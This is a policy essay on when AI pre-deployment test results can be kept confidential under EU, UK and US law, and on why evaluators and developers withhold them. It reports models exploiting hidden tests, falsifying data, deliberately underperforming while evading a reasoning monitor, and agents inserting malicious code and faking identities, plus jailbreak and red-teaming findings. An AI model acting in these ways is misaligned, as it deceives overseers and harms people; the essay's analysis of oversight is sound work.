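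The Court saw the unfinished state of the Commission's work as a reason for access, because people who learn about the options before the Commission chooses can still try to influence the choice. The Commission had treated the same fact as a reason to wait, but by the time it makes a formal proposal, it may already have discarded the option those people would have defended.

The ClientEarth ruling removed the general presumption of confidentiality, but the Commission can still refuse to release a particular document if it shows how disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. This is narrower than the announcement in ClientEarth (2018) that the Commission must now publish important documents on which it bases its decisions. The ruling also concerned lawmaking, and EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for some other files, such as those on state aid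 and mergers. They have treated negotiations with foreign governments under separate exceptions, as in *In 't Veld*.

ClientEarth's victory also came late. The Court ruled on 4 September 2018, four years after the requests, and the Commission had already disclosed the documents during the proceedings, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-57/16 P / Judgment* (2018), an entry in the case database of the EU's fundamental rights agency. The ruling still settled the question for later requests.

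### Britain's separate reasons for saying no

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has no single test of whether a document is finished. It has several exemptions, each with its own conditions:

- **Future publication (section 22).** When the request arrives, the authority must already intend to publish the information, and it must be reasonable to make the applicant wait. It need not have set a date.
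- **Ongoing research (section 22A).** The authority can withhold information from a continuing research programme that is due to produce a published report, if early release would be likely to harm the programme or certain interests connected with it. The report need not include the information requested.
- **Policy (section 35).** A government department can withhold information that relates to the formulation or development of government policy. Once it has decided the policy, it can no longer use this ground for statistics that informed the decision.
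- **National security (section 24).** The exemption must be necessary to safeguard national security.
- **Commercial interests (section 43).** The authority can withhold trade secrets, or information that would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests if released.

For all of these, the authority must also weigh the public interest and disclose the information unless the case for withholding it is stronger. A separate exemption covers information that an outsider gave to the authority in confidence. It could protect a developer's technical documents, but would apply less clearly to findings by the government's own testers.

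Section 22 would be of limited use to UK AISI because the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results and cannot claim that it intends to publish the rest. Section 22A could cover much more, including results that the institute plans to leave out, provided that the tests belong to a continuing research programme with a report planned for publication, not just a private report to a developer.

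Applying the policy exemption can require deciding when, if ever, a policy is finished. In a 2007 case about school budgets, the Information Tribunal, which then heard appeals on British information requests, rejected the idea that policymaking was a "seamless web" in which one policy always led into the next. It said that a statement to Parliament announcing a policy would normally mark the end of its formulation. A department can start developing the policy again later, but it cannot assume that every old document is still part of that work.

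Nobody appears to have obtained a published ruling on a request for UK AISI's test results, so how these exemptions apply to those results is uncertain. The institute's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has released some information related to AI safety, such as in response to a question about who could take part in a conference, but that is very different from releasing a report on a particular model's weaknesses.

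The same department's handling of a request about the 2024 general election is a better guide to what a dispute over test results might involve. The department at first refused two parts of the request on national security grounds, and the applicant complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which reviews such refusals. According to ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the department released the information sought in one of those parts during the investigation. The ICO did not uphold the complaint about national security.

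### A report that no official has to act on

Under American law, if the institute were a federal agency, it could cite *Sierra Club* and argue that its report has no legal consequences. The developer may have tightened a filter because of the report, but that is a practical effect, which was not enough to make the wildlife drafts final. The institute could also cite *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman*, decided on the same day as *Sears*. There, regional boards wrote reports for a national board that recovered excessive profits from government contractors. According to the syllabus reproduced by Chan Robles, the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 covered the reports because the regional boards had no power to decide the cases.

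A requester could answer that the regional boards were advising someone in government who would make the decision. Here the developer decides whether to release the model, and the privilege exists to protect the quality of the agency's decisions, not a company's. The agency might reply that it was helping the government develop its broader policy on AI. It could cite a footnote in *Sears*, where the US Supreme Court said that an agency need not identify a specific decision to claim the privilege, because agencies are always re-examining their policies.

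Two facts about the invented report favour the requester. First, the institute approved it and sent it out, whereas the wildlife agencies had done neither with their drafts. Second, the institute sent it to a company, while Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court declined to extend the exemption to letters from Native American tribes who were pressing their own interests in a dispute over water. The tribes sent those letters to the government, whereas the institute sent its report to a developer, but a developer with a product to sell also has its own interests.

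The requester has the stronger case for disclosure of the approved report, and an even stronger one for the raw scores. Early drafts and internal advice about how to respond are different, because there the agency has the stronger case for withholding. If a report counted as final only when it had legal consequences, an institute with no legal powers could never produce a final report. The bodies with the least formal power could then keep the most secret, even when companies routinely followed their advice.

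In the EU version, the hypothetical advisory body sits within the Commission, because the EU's AI Act gives the Commission itself enforcement powers over some models. Article 4(3) protects an institution's own decision-making, so the developer's pending launch would not be enough to justify withholding the report. The Commission would have to name one of its own decisions that disclosure would harm. If it named a future AI law, the requester could reply that the report was part of preparing that law and that *ClientEarth* favoured access. That reply would be stronger if the report was written to compare options for the law than if it was a test report that officials only later found useful.

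In Britain, officials could treat the report as part of developing policy. The AI Security Institute says that its tests help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". But the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute's work helps companies decide about deployment. A report written to help a company decide relates to that company's choice, so officials would also have to show a real link to policy. It is more natural to view the report as finished research, which weakens any claim under section 22A unless a published report is still to come.

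Officials can still withhold a report that the law treats as finished. In January 2026 the minister responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan, declined to tell Parliament which developers had given UK AISI early access to their models. His answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cited commercial and security sensitivities, and the British exemptions for both can still apply after the assessment ends. American and EU law also have exceptions for commercial information and security that do not depend on whether the work is complete. Officials who can no longer argue that a report is unfinished would, however, have to identify a commercial or security harm to keep withholding it.

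Even a successful request would probably come too late to affect the release. British and American authorities normally have 20 working days to respond and EU institutions have 15, and all three can extend the deadline. In the invented case, the institute tested the model three weeks, or 15 working days, before launch. Even an outsider who learned of the test that day and filed a request at once might not get an EU institution's answer until launch day, and a British or American answer would be due a week later.

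## Reasons for keeping AI tests confidential

An evaluator who wants to withhold part of a finished assessment has to identify a harm that publishing it would cause. In AI testing, there are five common candidates. Developers could train models on published test questions, and attackers could use the findings. Publication could also expose trade secrets, or reveal a weakness before developers have had time to fix it. Finally, developers might stop cooperating if evaluators published too much. Each of these is a reason to withhold part of an evaluation, but seldom all of it.

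### Test questions a model has already seen

Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of tasks of a certain kind, and an evaluator gives it 100 of them. If half of the tasks leaked into its training data along with their answers, the model gets those 50 right from memory and solves 40 percent of the other 50, for a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 percent. In general, a model with true ability *p* that has memorised a share *m* of the test will score *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*. Evaluators could calculate *p* from the score if they knew *m*, but they rarely do. A model that has memorised nothing and solves 70 percent of new tasks would get the same score as one that has memorised 70 percent of the test and can't solve any new tasks.

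Leaked questions can raise a model's score on a mathematics test, because the model can memorise the answers. They can also help lower its score on a test of dangerous abilities, which a developer in a hurry to launch would prefer. Suppose a model can complete 40 percent of the tasks on a 100-task test, and it recognises 50 of them from a leak. If the developer trains it to fail those 50, its score drops to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. With an alarm set at 30 percent, the model would pass. The AI Security Institute has raised the concern that someone might manipulate systems to fail particular tasks in this way. It also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning its prompts separate from those it scores, because using the same tasks for both would make a model look more capable than it is.

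Test material can end up in training data in the ordinary course of development. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, some public and some held back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mix that also included the public test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used in training. The correction isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic to make it, and the new scores were meaningful only because the puzzles' owners had kept some puzzles back.

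Hiding the questions from the public doesn't help if the model can find the answers during the test. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half of the time. In some tasks the model's intermediate submissions contained code to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR did not consider either number robust.

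Critics of secret tests object that outsiders can't check them. A wrong answer key could go unnoticed for years, and a test described as expert-level might be easy. Evaluators can partly address this objection by publishing how they built a test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its chemistry and biology sets each had more than 280 open-ended questions, on which human experts averaged 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. Readers can tell from these scores that the questions are hard, but not whether any particular answer in the key is wrong. Only someone who has seen the questions can check that, so an evaluator that keeps them secret should show them to independent experts.

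UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, first explained its secrecy in February 2024, when it said it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". The risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold questions, answer keys and exact prompts, but a weaker one to withhold the general method. In practice, the institute has published a fair amount about its methods, including the software it uses to run its tests.

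The risk of gaming justifies keeping test questions and answers secret while the evaluator is still using them, but it does not justify hiding the threshold. A developer that knows the threshold is 30 percent, but has not seen the questions, has to make the model do worse on that whole class of task. It might remove the ability or train the model to conceal it. Concealment is a real problem, and the Federal Reserve had a similar worry about banks when it kept its stress-test models secret, but hiding the threshold would not prevent it. Once the evaluator retires a set of questions, it can publish them unless they are dangerous in themselves.

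### Findings that could help an attacker

Evaluators testing whether a model could help a novice produce a dangerous virus must identify the steps novices find hardest, write tasks around those steps, and collect good answers to grade against. An attacker could use that material even without AI. UK AISI says that detailed work on how harm might occur often requires highly sensitive information about specific methods and the people who might use them. Publishing the score alone reveals far less, though it may suggest to an attacker which model to try.

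The AI Security Institute withheld the details of its high-risk tasks from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, to prevent misuse. The report did include the finding that people without expertise who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* discloses less, omitting its work on dual-use science, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. It says the institute cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

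The AI Security Institute has been more open about its hacking tests. In 2026 it announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, but it did not give readers a way to repeat the attack.

None of this shows that anyone has used a published evaluation to cause harm. The study of novices shows only that a model can be dangerous if misused. Once a model is on sale, attackers can learn what it can do by trying it. Hospitals, software companies and legislators are much less likely to test it themselves, so withholding results may leave defenders knowing less than attackers.

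A defender of secrecy can reply that serious testing takes weeks of expert work, and a published result spares attackers that work. Attackers would find it especially useful to know which model helps most with a particular weapon. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* withholds this information by pooling results, and the institute said it did not intend to compare specific models or developers. But pooling also prevents a customer or a member of Parliament from asking a particular company about its result.

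The danger to the public justifies keeping test tasks, correct answers and detailed routes to harm confidential. In biology, that secrecy may need to last indefinitely because vulnerability to a virus can't be patched the way a software flaw can. The danger rarely justifies withholding a general result after the model's release. A threshold can be sensitive if it is precise enough to reveal the step that officials fear most, and the American government has classified the threshold in its own framework. A threshold such as "completes a simulated network attack without human help" gives an attacker very little information.

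Evaluators sometimes have to decide whether to share their findings even with the developer. UK AISI has said it is still working out how to tell a company about findings that may bear on national security. If it withholds too much, the developer may not know what to fix.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and it may work for anyone who can use the model until the developer blocks it. Publishing a jailbreak immediately therefore gives attackers a working method. If evaluators tell the developer first and wait, they may be able to publish it after it stops working.

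The *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that some were becoming much harder to find. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. This strengthens the case for delaying publication, because a jailbreak that took experts days to find is valuable to someone who could never have found it alone, whereas publishing one that anyone can find in ten minutes changes little.

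Developers' internal defences have similar gaps. METR announced in March 2026 that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also revealed new vulnerabilities.

Evaluators who wait for a fix before publishing a jailbreak may never get one. A developer under no outside pressure can take its time, and it may block one wording of an attack while the underlying trick still works. If "fixed" means that the model has no known weaknesses left, UK AISI's record suggests that evaluators could wait forever. Security researchers have dealt with this problem in ordinary software by giving the maker a set period, often 90 days, and then publishing the flaw even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Evaluators could do the same for each jailbreak.

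A deadline works less well for a downloadable model because the developer mostly can't repair it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so this is a significant exception. For open models, an evaluator may have to keep the attack secret for much longer while still warning people that the safeguards fail.

An unfixed weakness therefore justifies withholding the method of attack until there is a fix or the deadline passes, but not concealing that the safeguards failed or how badly. Attackers already know that UK AISI has broken every system it tested, so they learn little from hearing it has broken another. The Government Accountability Office made the same distinction when it named the four chatbots it had tested but withheld the prompts that worked.

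### Trade secrets

Evaluators may see information that is valuable to competitors, such as source code, training data or unannounced products. Even fairly limited access can reveal more than a developer intended. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out details of the model's size and internal design. People who evaluate models for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

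Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key was for publicly available models, and METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. The incident makes it easier to understand why developers are cautious about giving evaluators access. It has less bearing on whether to publish results, because a thief who breaks into an evaluator's computers can steal information whether or not it is published.

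Trade secrets usually make up a small part of a published evaluation report. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had removed from the public version. The removals included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. A developer has a plausible commercial reason to protect long extracts of reasoning, since a competitor could train its own model on them. It is much harder to argue that a score or a conclusion about risk reveals how the company built the model.

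However, a developer may call information "commercially sensitive" because it is embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage from the discovery of worrying behaviour among the risks of giving evaluators more access. That risk is real for the developer, but public scrutiny works partly through bad publicity, so preventing it is a poor reason for secrecy. An evaluator can help readers distinguish commercially sensitive omissions from embarrassing ones by saying whether the missing material affected its conclusions, as Sato did, although readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

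METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", to keep a test from revealing a forthcoming product. Its staff refer to the "playful-panda lab" even when both people in a conversation know which company they mean. They also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, because if they always said so when it was true, refusing to answer would imply that they had access.

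The same logic may help explain why the British minister would not tell Parliament which developers had given UK AISI early access. But the question he was answering, published by Parallel Parliament, was about models that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had already released. It also referred to the early access to Gemini 3 that Google DeepMind had given the institute. Trade secrecy can cover the fact of a test until launch, but it does not cover test results for a model already on sale. It can cover design and training details for as long as they give the company an advantage, perhaps for years.

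### What evaluators agree not to publish

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR said both sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not judging the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it remained free to publish anything that rested only on public information. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had described the same approval requirement in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

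OpenAI let METR report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, which is some evidence that OpenAI used its approval rights with restraint. But METR also concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's approval of that report is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if an evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

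METR obtained better terms for a study of how AI companies use their own models internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public version. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

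The companies had no veto over the final text, but they kept control over what METR could put in it. They could remove or anonymise their own information, and METR pointed this out only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave without any public announcement at any time before approving the use of their information.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators say outside their reports. METR's policy tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. For example, they may say publicly that one model did better than another on METR's tests, but outside official communications they should avoid claiming that no company has anything close to a certain ability. Without this rule, a journalist could piece together an unreleased model's abilities from a few careful answers. But the rule also prevents some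 of the best-informed experts from correcting a misleading public debate.

A short testing window can limit what evaluators publish, even without a confidentiality clause. METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 only a week before OpenAI released the model. Charnock and colleagues found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Longer tests take up developers' staff time and may disrupt a launch, so a company can have honest reasons for keeping them short. But an evaluator who has only a week with an earlier version of a model has less to report, so readers cannot safely take a lack of alarming findings as reassurance.

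### Would developers refuse to be tested?

Because British testing is voluntary, a developer might respond to a damaging report from UK AISI by refusing to submit its next model. The public would then lose the benefit of the test as well as the report. In the hypothetical cyberattack case, without the test, nobody would have found the problem and the developer would not have tightened its filter. Evaluators might therefore do more good by reporting privately than by insisting on publication and losing access.

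METR provides the best evidence that evaluators take this possibility seriously. It said it let companies withdraw silently from the *Frontier Risk Report*, and set a relatively high bar for challenging their redactions, partly because its work relied on strong relationships with them. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. However, METR was describing its own caution, not a threat from any company.

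Developers have also kept working with evaluators who criticised them. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and in November METR published a review of the same section of the company's next risk report.

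It is harder to tell from UK AISI's experience whether bad publicity leads companies to withhold models from testers. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported in August that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, but news reports linked that decision to the White House request about British testing.

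These cases are evidence that criticism doesn't always end access. They cannot show how developers would react to harsher reports, because evaluators may have softened or left out the findings most likely to drive a company away. Private threats would also be hard to detect, and if a fifth company had joined METR's study and then used the silent exit, the report would not name it. The evidence that publication has caused developers to withdraw is therefore weak, but that isn't strong evidence that it never has or never would.

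Keeping tests confidential to preserve voluntary access also gives the company being tested a say in what the public learns, even if no developer ever threatens to leave. The more an evaluator fears losing access, the larger that say becomes. A defender could reply that private testing still helps officials and leads companies to fix faults. The UK AI Security Institute worked mainly this way at first, sharing its results mostly within government and with AI companies until late 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

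Evaluators could keep most of that benefit by setting the same publication terms for every developer before testing starts, and by announcing when a company refuses them or withdraws. Developers would then have a reason not to refuse. One with a popular product might still do so, particularly if its competitors did too, so this would reduce the risk without removing it.

Evaluators need developers to cooperate voluntarily. At most, this justifies letting a developer check a draft for errors and confidential details, and delaying the results until the model's release. It does not justify letting the developer veto conclusions, or concealing which companies refused a test. If the law required developers to submit their models for testing, this reason for secrecy would largely disappear, but evaluators would still have to protect test questions, dangerous details, unfixed weaknesses and trade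 secrets.

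## What the public learns about pre-deployment tests

In practice, developers and evaluators decide what to keep secret, and most of what the public learns comes from the company that built the model. On launch day the company usually publishes a system card, which may summarise outside evaluators' tests as well as its own. The evaluators sometimes publish their own reports, and a few laws now require developers to publish certain documents.

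Even government testers' findings often reach the public through the developer. In 2025 CyberScoop reported that researchers had found a way to take over another user's ChatGPT agent that worked about half of the time. It also reported OpenAI's description of what it had given UK AISI, including prototypes of its safeguards and models without guardrails. Readers learned a good deal from these accounts, but the company being tested had chosen what to include.

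That dependence matters most when a developer claims to have fixed a problem. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyberattack jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This resembles the invented case of the tightened filter, except that the public knew nobody in government had checked the repair.

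### What came out about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day OpenAI announced the model's release. It is one of the more complete public records of outside testing, with results from five named evaluators and four unnamed companies.

| Tester | Main results in the card | Limits and omissions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated runs, and in 2 of 500 when its instructions ruled out internet access more clearly | Astra often suspected a simulation; the institute did not complete some of its tests of how easily the model could evade monitoring |
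| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing lasted three days |
| SecureBio | Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test (57.8 percent); with safeguards on, it refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused | SecureBio was unsure whether one worrying answer would work in practice |
| Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | The card does not name the products affected |
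| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in outside material hijacked Astra in 8.5 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts, against 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | The attacks came from a fixed, curated set |
| Four private companies | They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | The card does not name the companies |

Some of what the public learns reflects badly on OpenAI. In UK AISI's simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and built their trust so they would accept malicious code. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because its testing window was short and Astra often recognised in its reasoning that it was being tested.

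OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If Astra ever did this unprompted, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This finding affects how readers should treat every other score in the card. OpenAI's decision to publish it also suggests that the card was not meant only as advertising.

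OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra had broken into and the details of the attacks, because the products' makers might not have fixed the weaknesses yet. It also withheld three scenarios for biological attacks, which it had shown to a few trusted outsiders. These omissions fit the reasons for keeping unfixed weaknesses and dangerous knowledge secret. The largest omission, from the card's chapter on safeguards, is harder to assess. The chapter summarizes an internal report that OpenAI's leaders relied on when they decided the safeguards were good enough for launch. OpenAI said the full report included details that could help attackers. That is plausible, but it leaves the public with many of the results and only part of the reasoning behind the decision.

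The card's account of outside testing does not mention any test by the US government. Readers cannot tell from it whether the government tested Astra or, if it did, whether it found anything.

A missing comparison can also mislead. OpenAI said in the card's main points that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it kept more reliably to what its users and developers intended. Several tests in the card, including Apollo's, support this. But the card gave no GPT-5.6 Sol figure for UK AISI's test of attacks on outside software projects. UK AISI's figures, which came out after the launch, showed that Astra had done worse on this test, completing such an attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

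The later figures don't prove that OpenAI's general claim was wrong. The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that the attacks became much rarer when researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds. It is also unclear why the card's figure of 60 runs in 499 (12 percent) is so far below 29.2 percent. The two figures may count different things or come from different sets of runs. Still, someone who read only the card on launch day would not have known that Astra had done worse than its predecessor on a government-designed test.

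UK AISI announced in December, three months after Astra launched to customers, that the model had completed the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute had also seen Astra and its successor carry out original security research on their own, which it had not observed in earlier models.

Publication did let outsiders challenge OpenAI's conclusions. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, disputed several in the system card, including that Astra could not hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI revised the card repeatedly in September, correcting some health scores after finding a mistake in how it had run the test and giving more prominence to the limits of its alignment tests. The card's change log records these revisions,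 so readers can at least see that the first version was wrong or incomplete.

Companies normally publish a system card when they launch a model, so the public may get only a few sentences about the tests that lead a company to cancel a launch. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal testing. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users accurately what it had done, Eastern Eye reports.

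### What the law requires developers to publish

California passed the first American law on this subject, SB 53, in September 2025. Three months earlier, a group of academics had advised the state's governor that AI companies had no settled norms for transparency. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), listed pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public knew too little. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information that outsiders can check.

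SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

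The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where it can, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. Other information goes only to the state. Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of serious safety incidents. Outsiders cannot get these filings through the state's public-records law.

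In the invented case, the developer would have to disclose that a government institute had tested its model. It might not have to disclose that the model completed most of a cyberattack, because the duty to publish results covers assessments the company makes under its own framework. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not safely claim that outside testing had found nothing, though it could probably say very little.

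California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including any failure to follow the company's own safety framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as such a failure. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate", so the law may give companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

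New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended Act relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover Astra's launch.

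Illinois's SB 315 stands out for its use of audits. An auditor can read material that the public cannot and check whether a company did what it promised in its framework. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that policymakers in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety plans with annual outside audits. An audit's value to the public depends on whether the auditor's conclusions become public and whether the framework is specific enough for an auditor to find a breach.

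EU rules give officials more information about these tests than they give the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. A developer can show that it complies by following the Act's Code of Practice, which calls for it to send the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. The model report covers the developer's tests and safeguards, and includes any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to their confidentiality agreements. Under the Code, the developer publishes a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive material. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets, source code and security information they receive.

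The developer in the invented case would therefore probably have to tell the AI Office much more about the cyberattack test than it would have to tell Californians. The Commission could question the company and eventually fine it, which comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a published summary does. But EU citizens would have to trust the Commission to do this, and they might have little information to judge whether it had.

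### How much developers disclose

Two studies from December 2025 tried to measure disclosure across the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by a Stanford-led team, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering how they build their models, what the models can do, and how people use them. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The team had changed many of the indicators and added companies since 2024, so the fall does not prove that any particular company had become more secretive. The range of scores is more informative, because IBM's 95 shows that most of the disclosures are at least possible, although a company selling mainly to businesses may have more to gain from them than one with a popular chatbot.

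The index covers much more than testing, so a company could score well by describing its data and energy use while revealing little about what outside evaluators found.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, the kind of document that SB 53 now requires. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

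The frameworks did especially badly on the points an outsider would need to judge a release decision. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. SB 53 may help, because it requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework.

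These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which came from earlier work by members of the same organisation, SaferAI. The study also measured companies' written commitments, and a company might test its models more or less carefully than its framework requires. The study supports the narrower conclusion that an outsider who reads a framework usually cannot predict what test result would stop a launch. Someone who then reads the system card can see the score but has little to compare it with.

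### The report on 139 ways to break AI systems

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets included Meta's Llama model and software for making video avatars. These products were already available, so the exercise was not a pre-deployment evaluation, but the public had reason to want the results of this government test.

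The participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. For example, when they wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, they could get it to give information about joining terrorist groups. They also found that some categories in NIST's own guidance on AI risks were too vague to use. They wrote a report, which NIST never published.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises 2025 reporting by the magazine WIRED. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held back the study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's opposition to diversity programmes. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce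 Department declined to comment. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the study had never come out, and hinted at a political explanation by noting that the date was January 2025.

The evidence that NIST did not publish the report is therefore stronger than the evidence about why. If the reported motive is right, NIST was not trying to protect test questions, trade secrets or unfixed weaknesses. Those reasons could have justified removing the prompts that worked, but not withholding the criticism of NIST's guidance, which would not have helped an attacker. The companies' representatives attended the exercise, so they had a chance to learn about the weaknesses, but their customers did not.

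The public found out because some of the people involved talked to a reporter. As Pozen's theory would suggest, the secret was hard to keep because it involved 40 researchers from different organisations. The American government has also published this kind of work. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes what CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, learned from a later contest to attack AI agents. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research.

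### What silence tells an outsider

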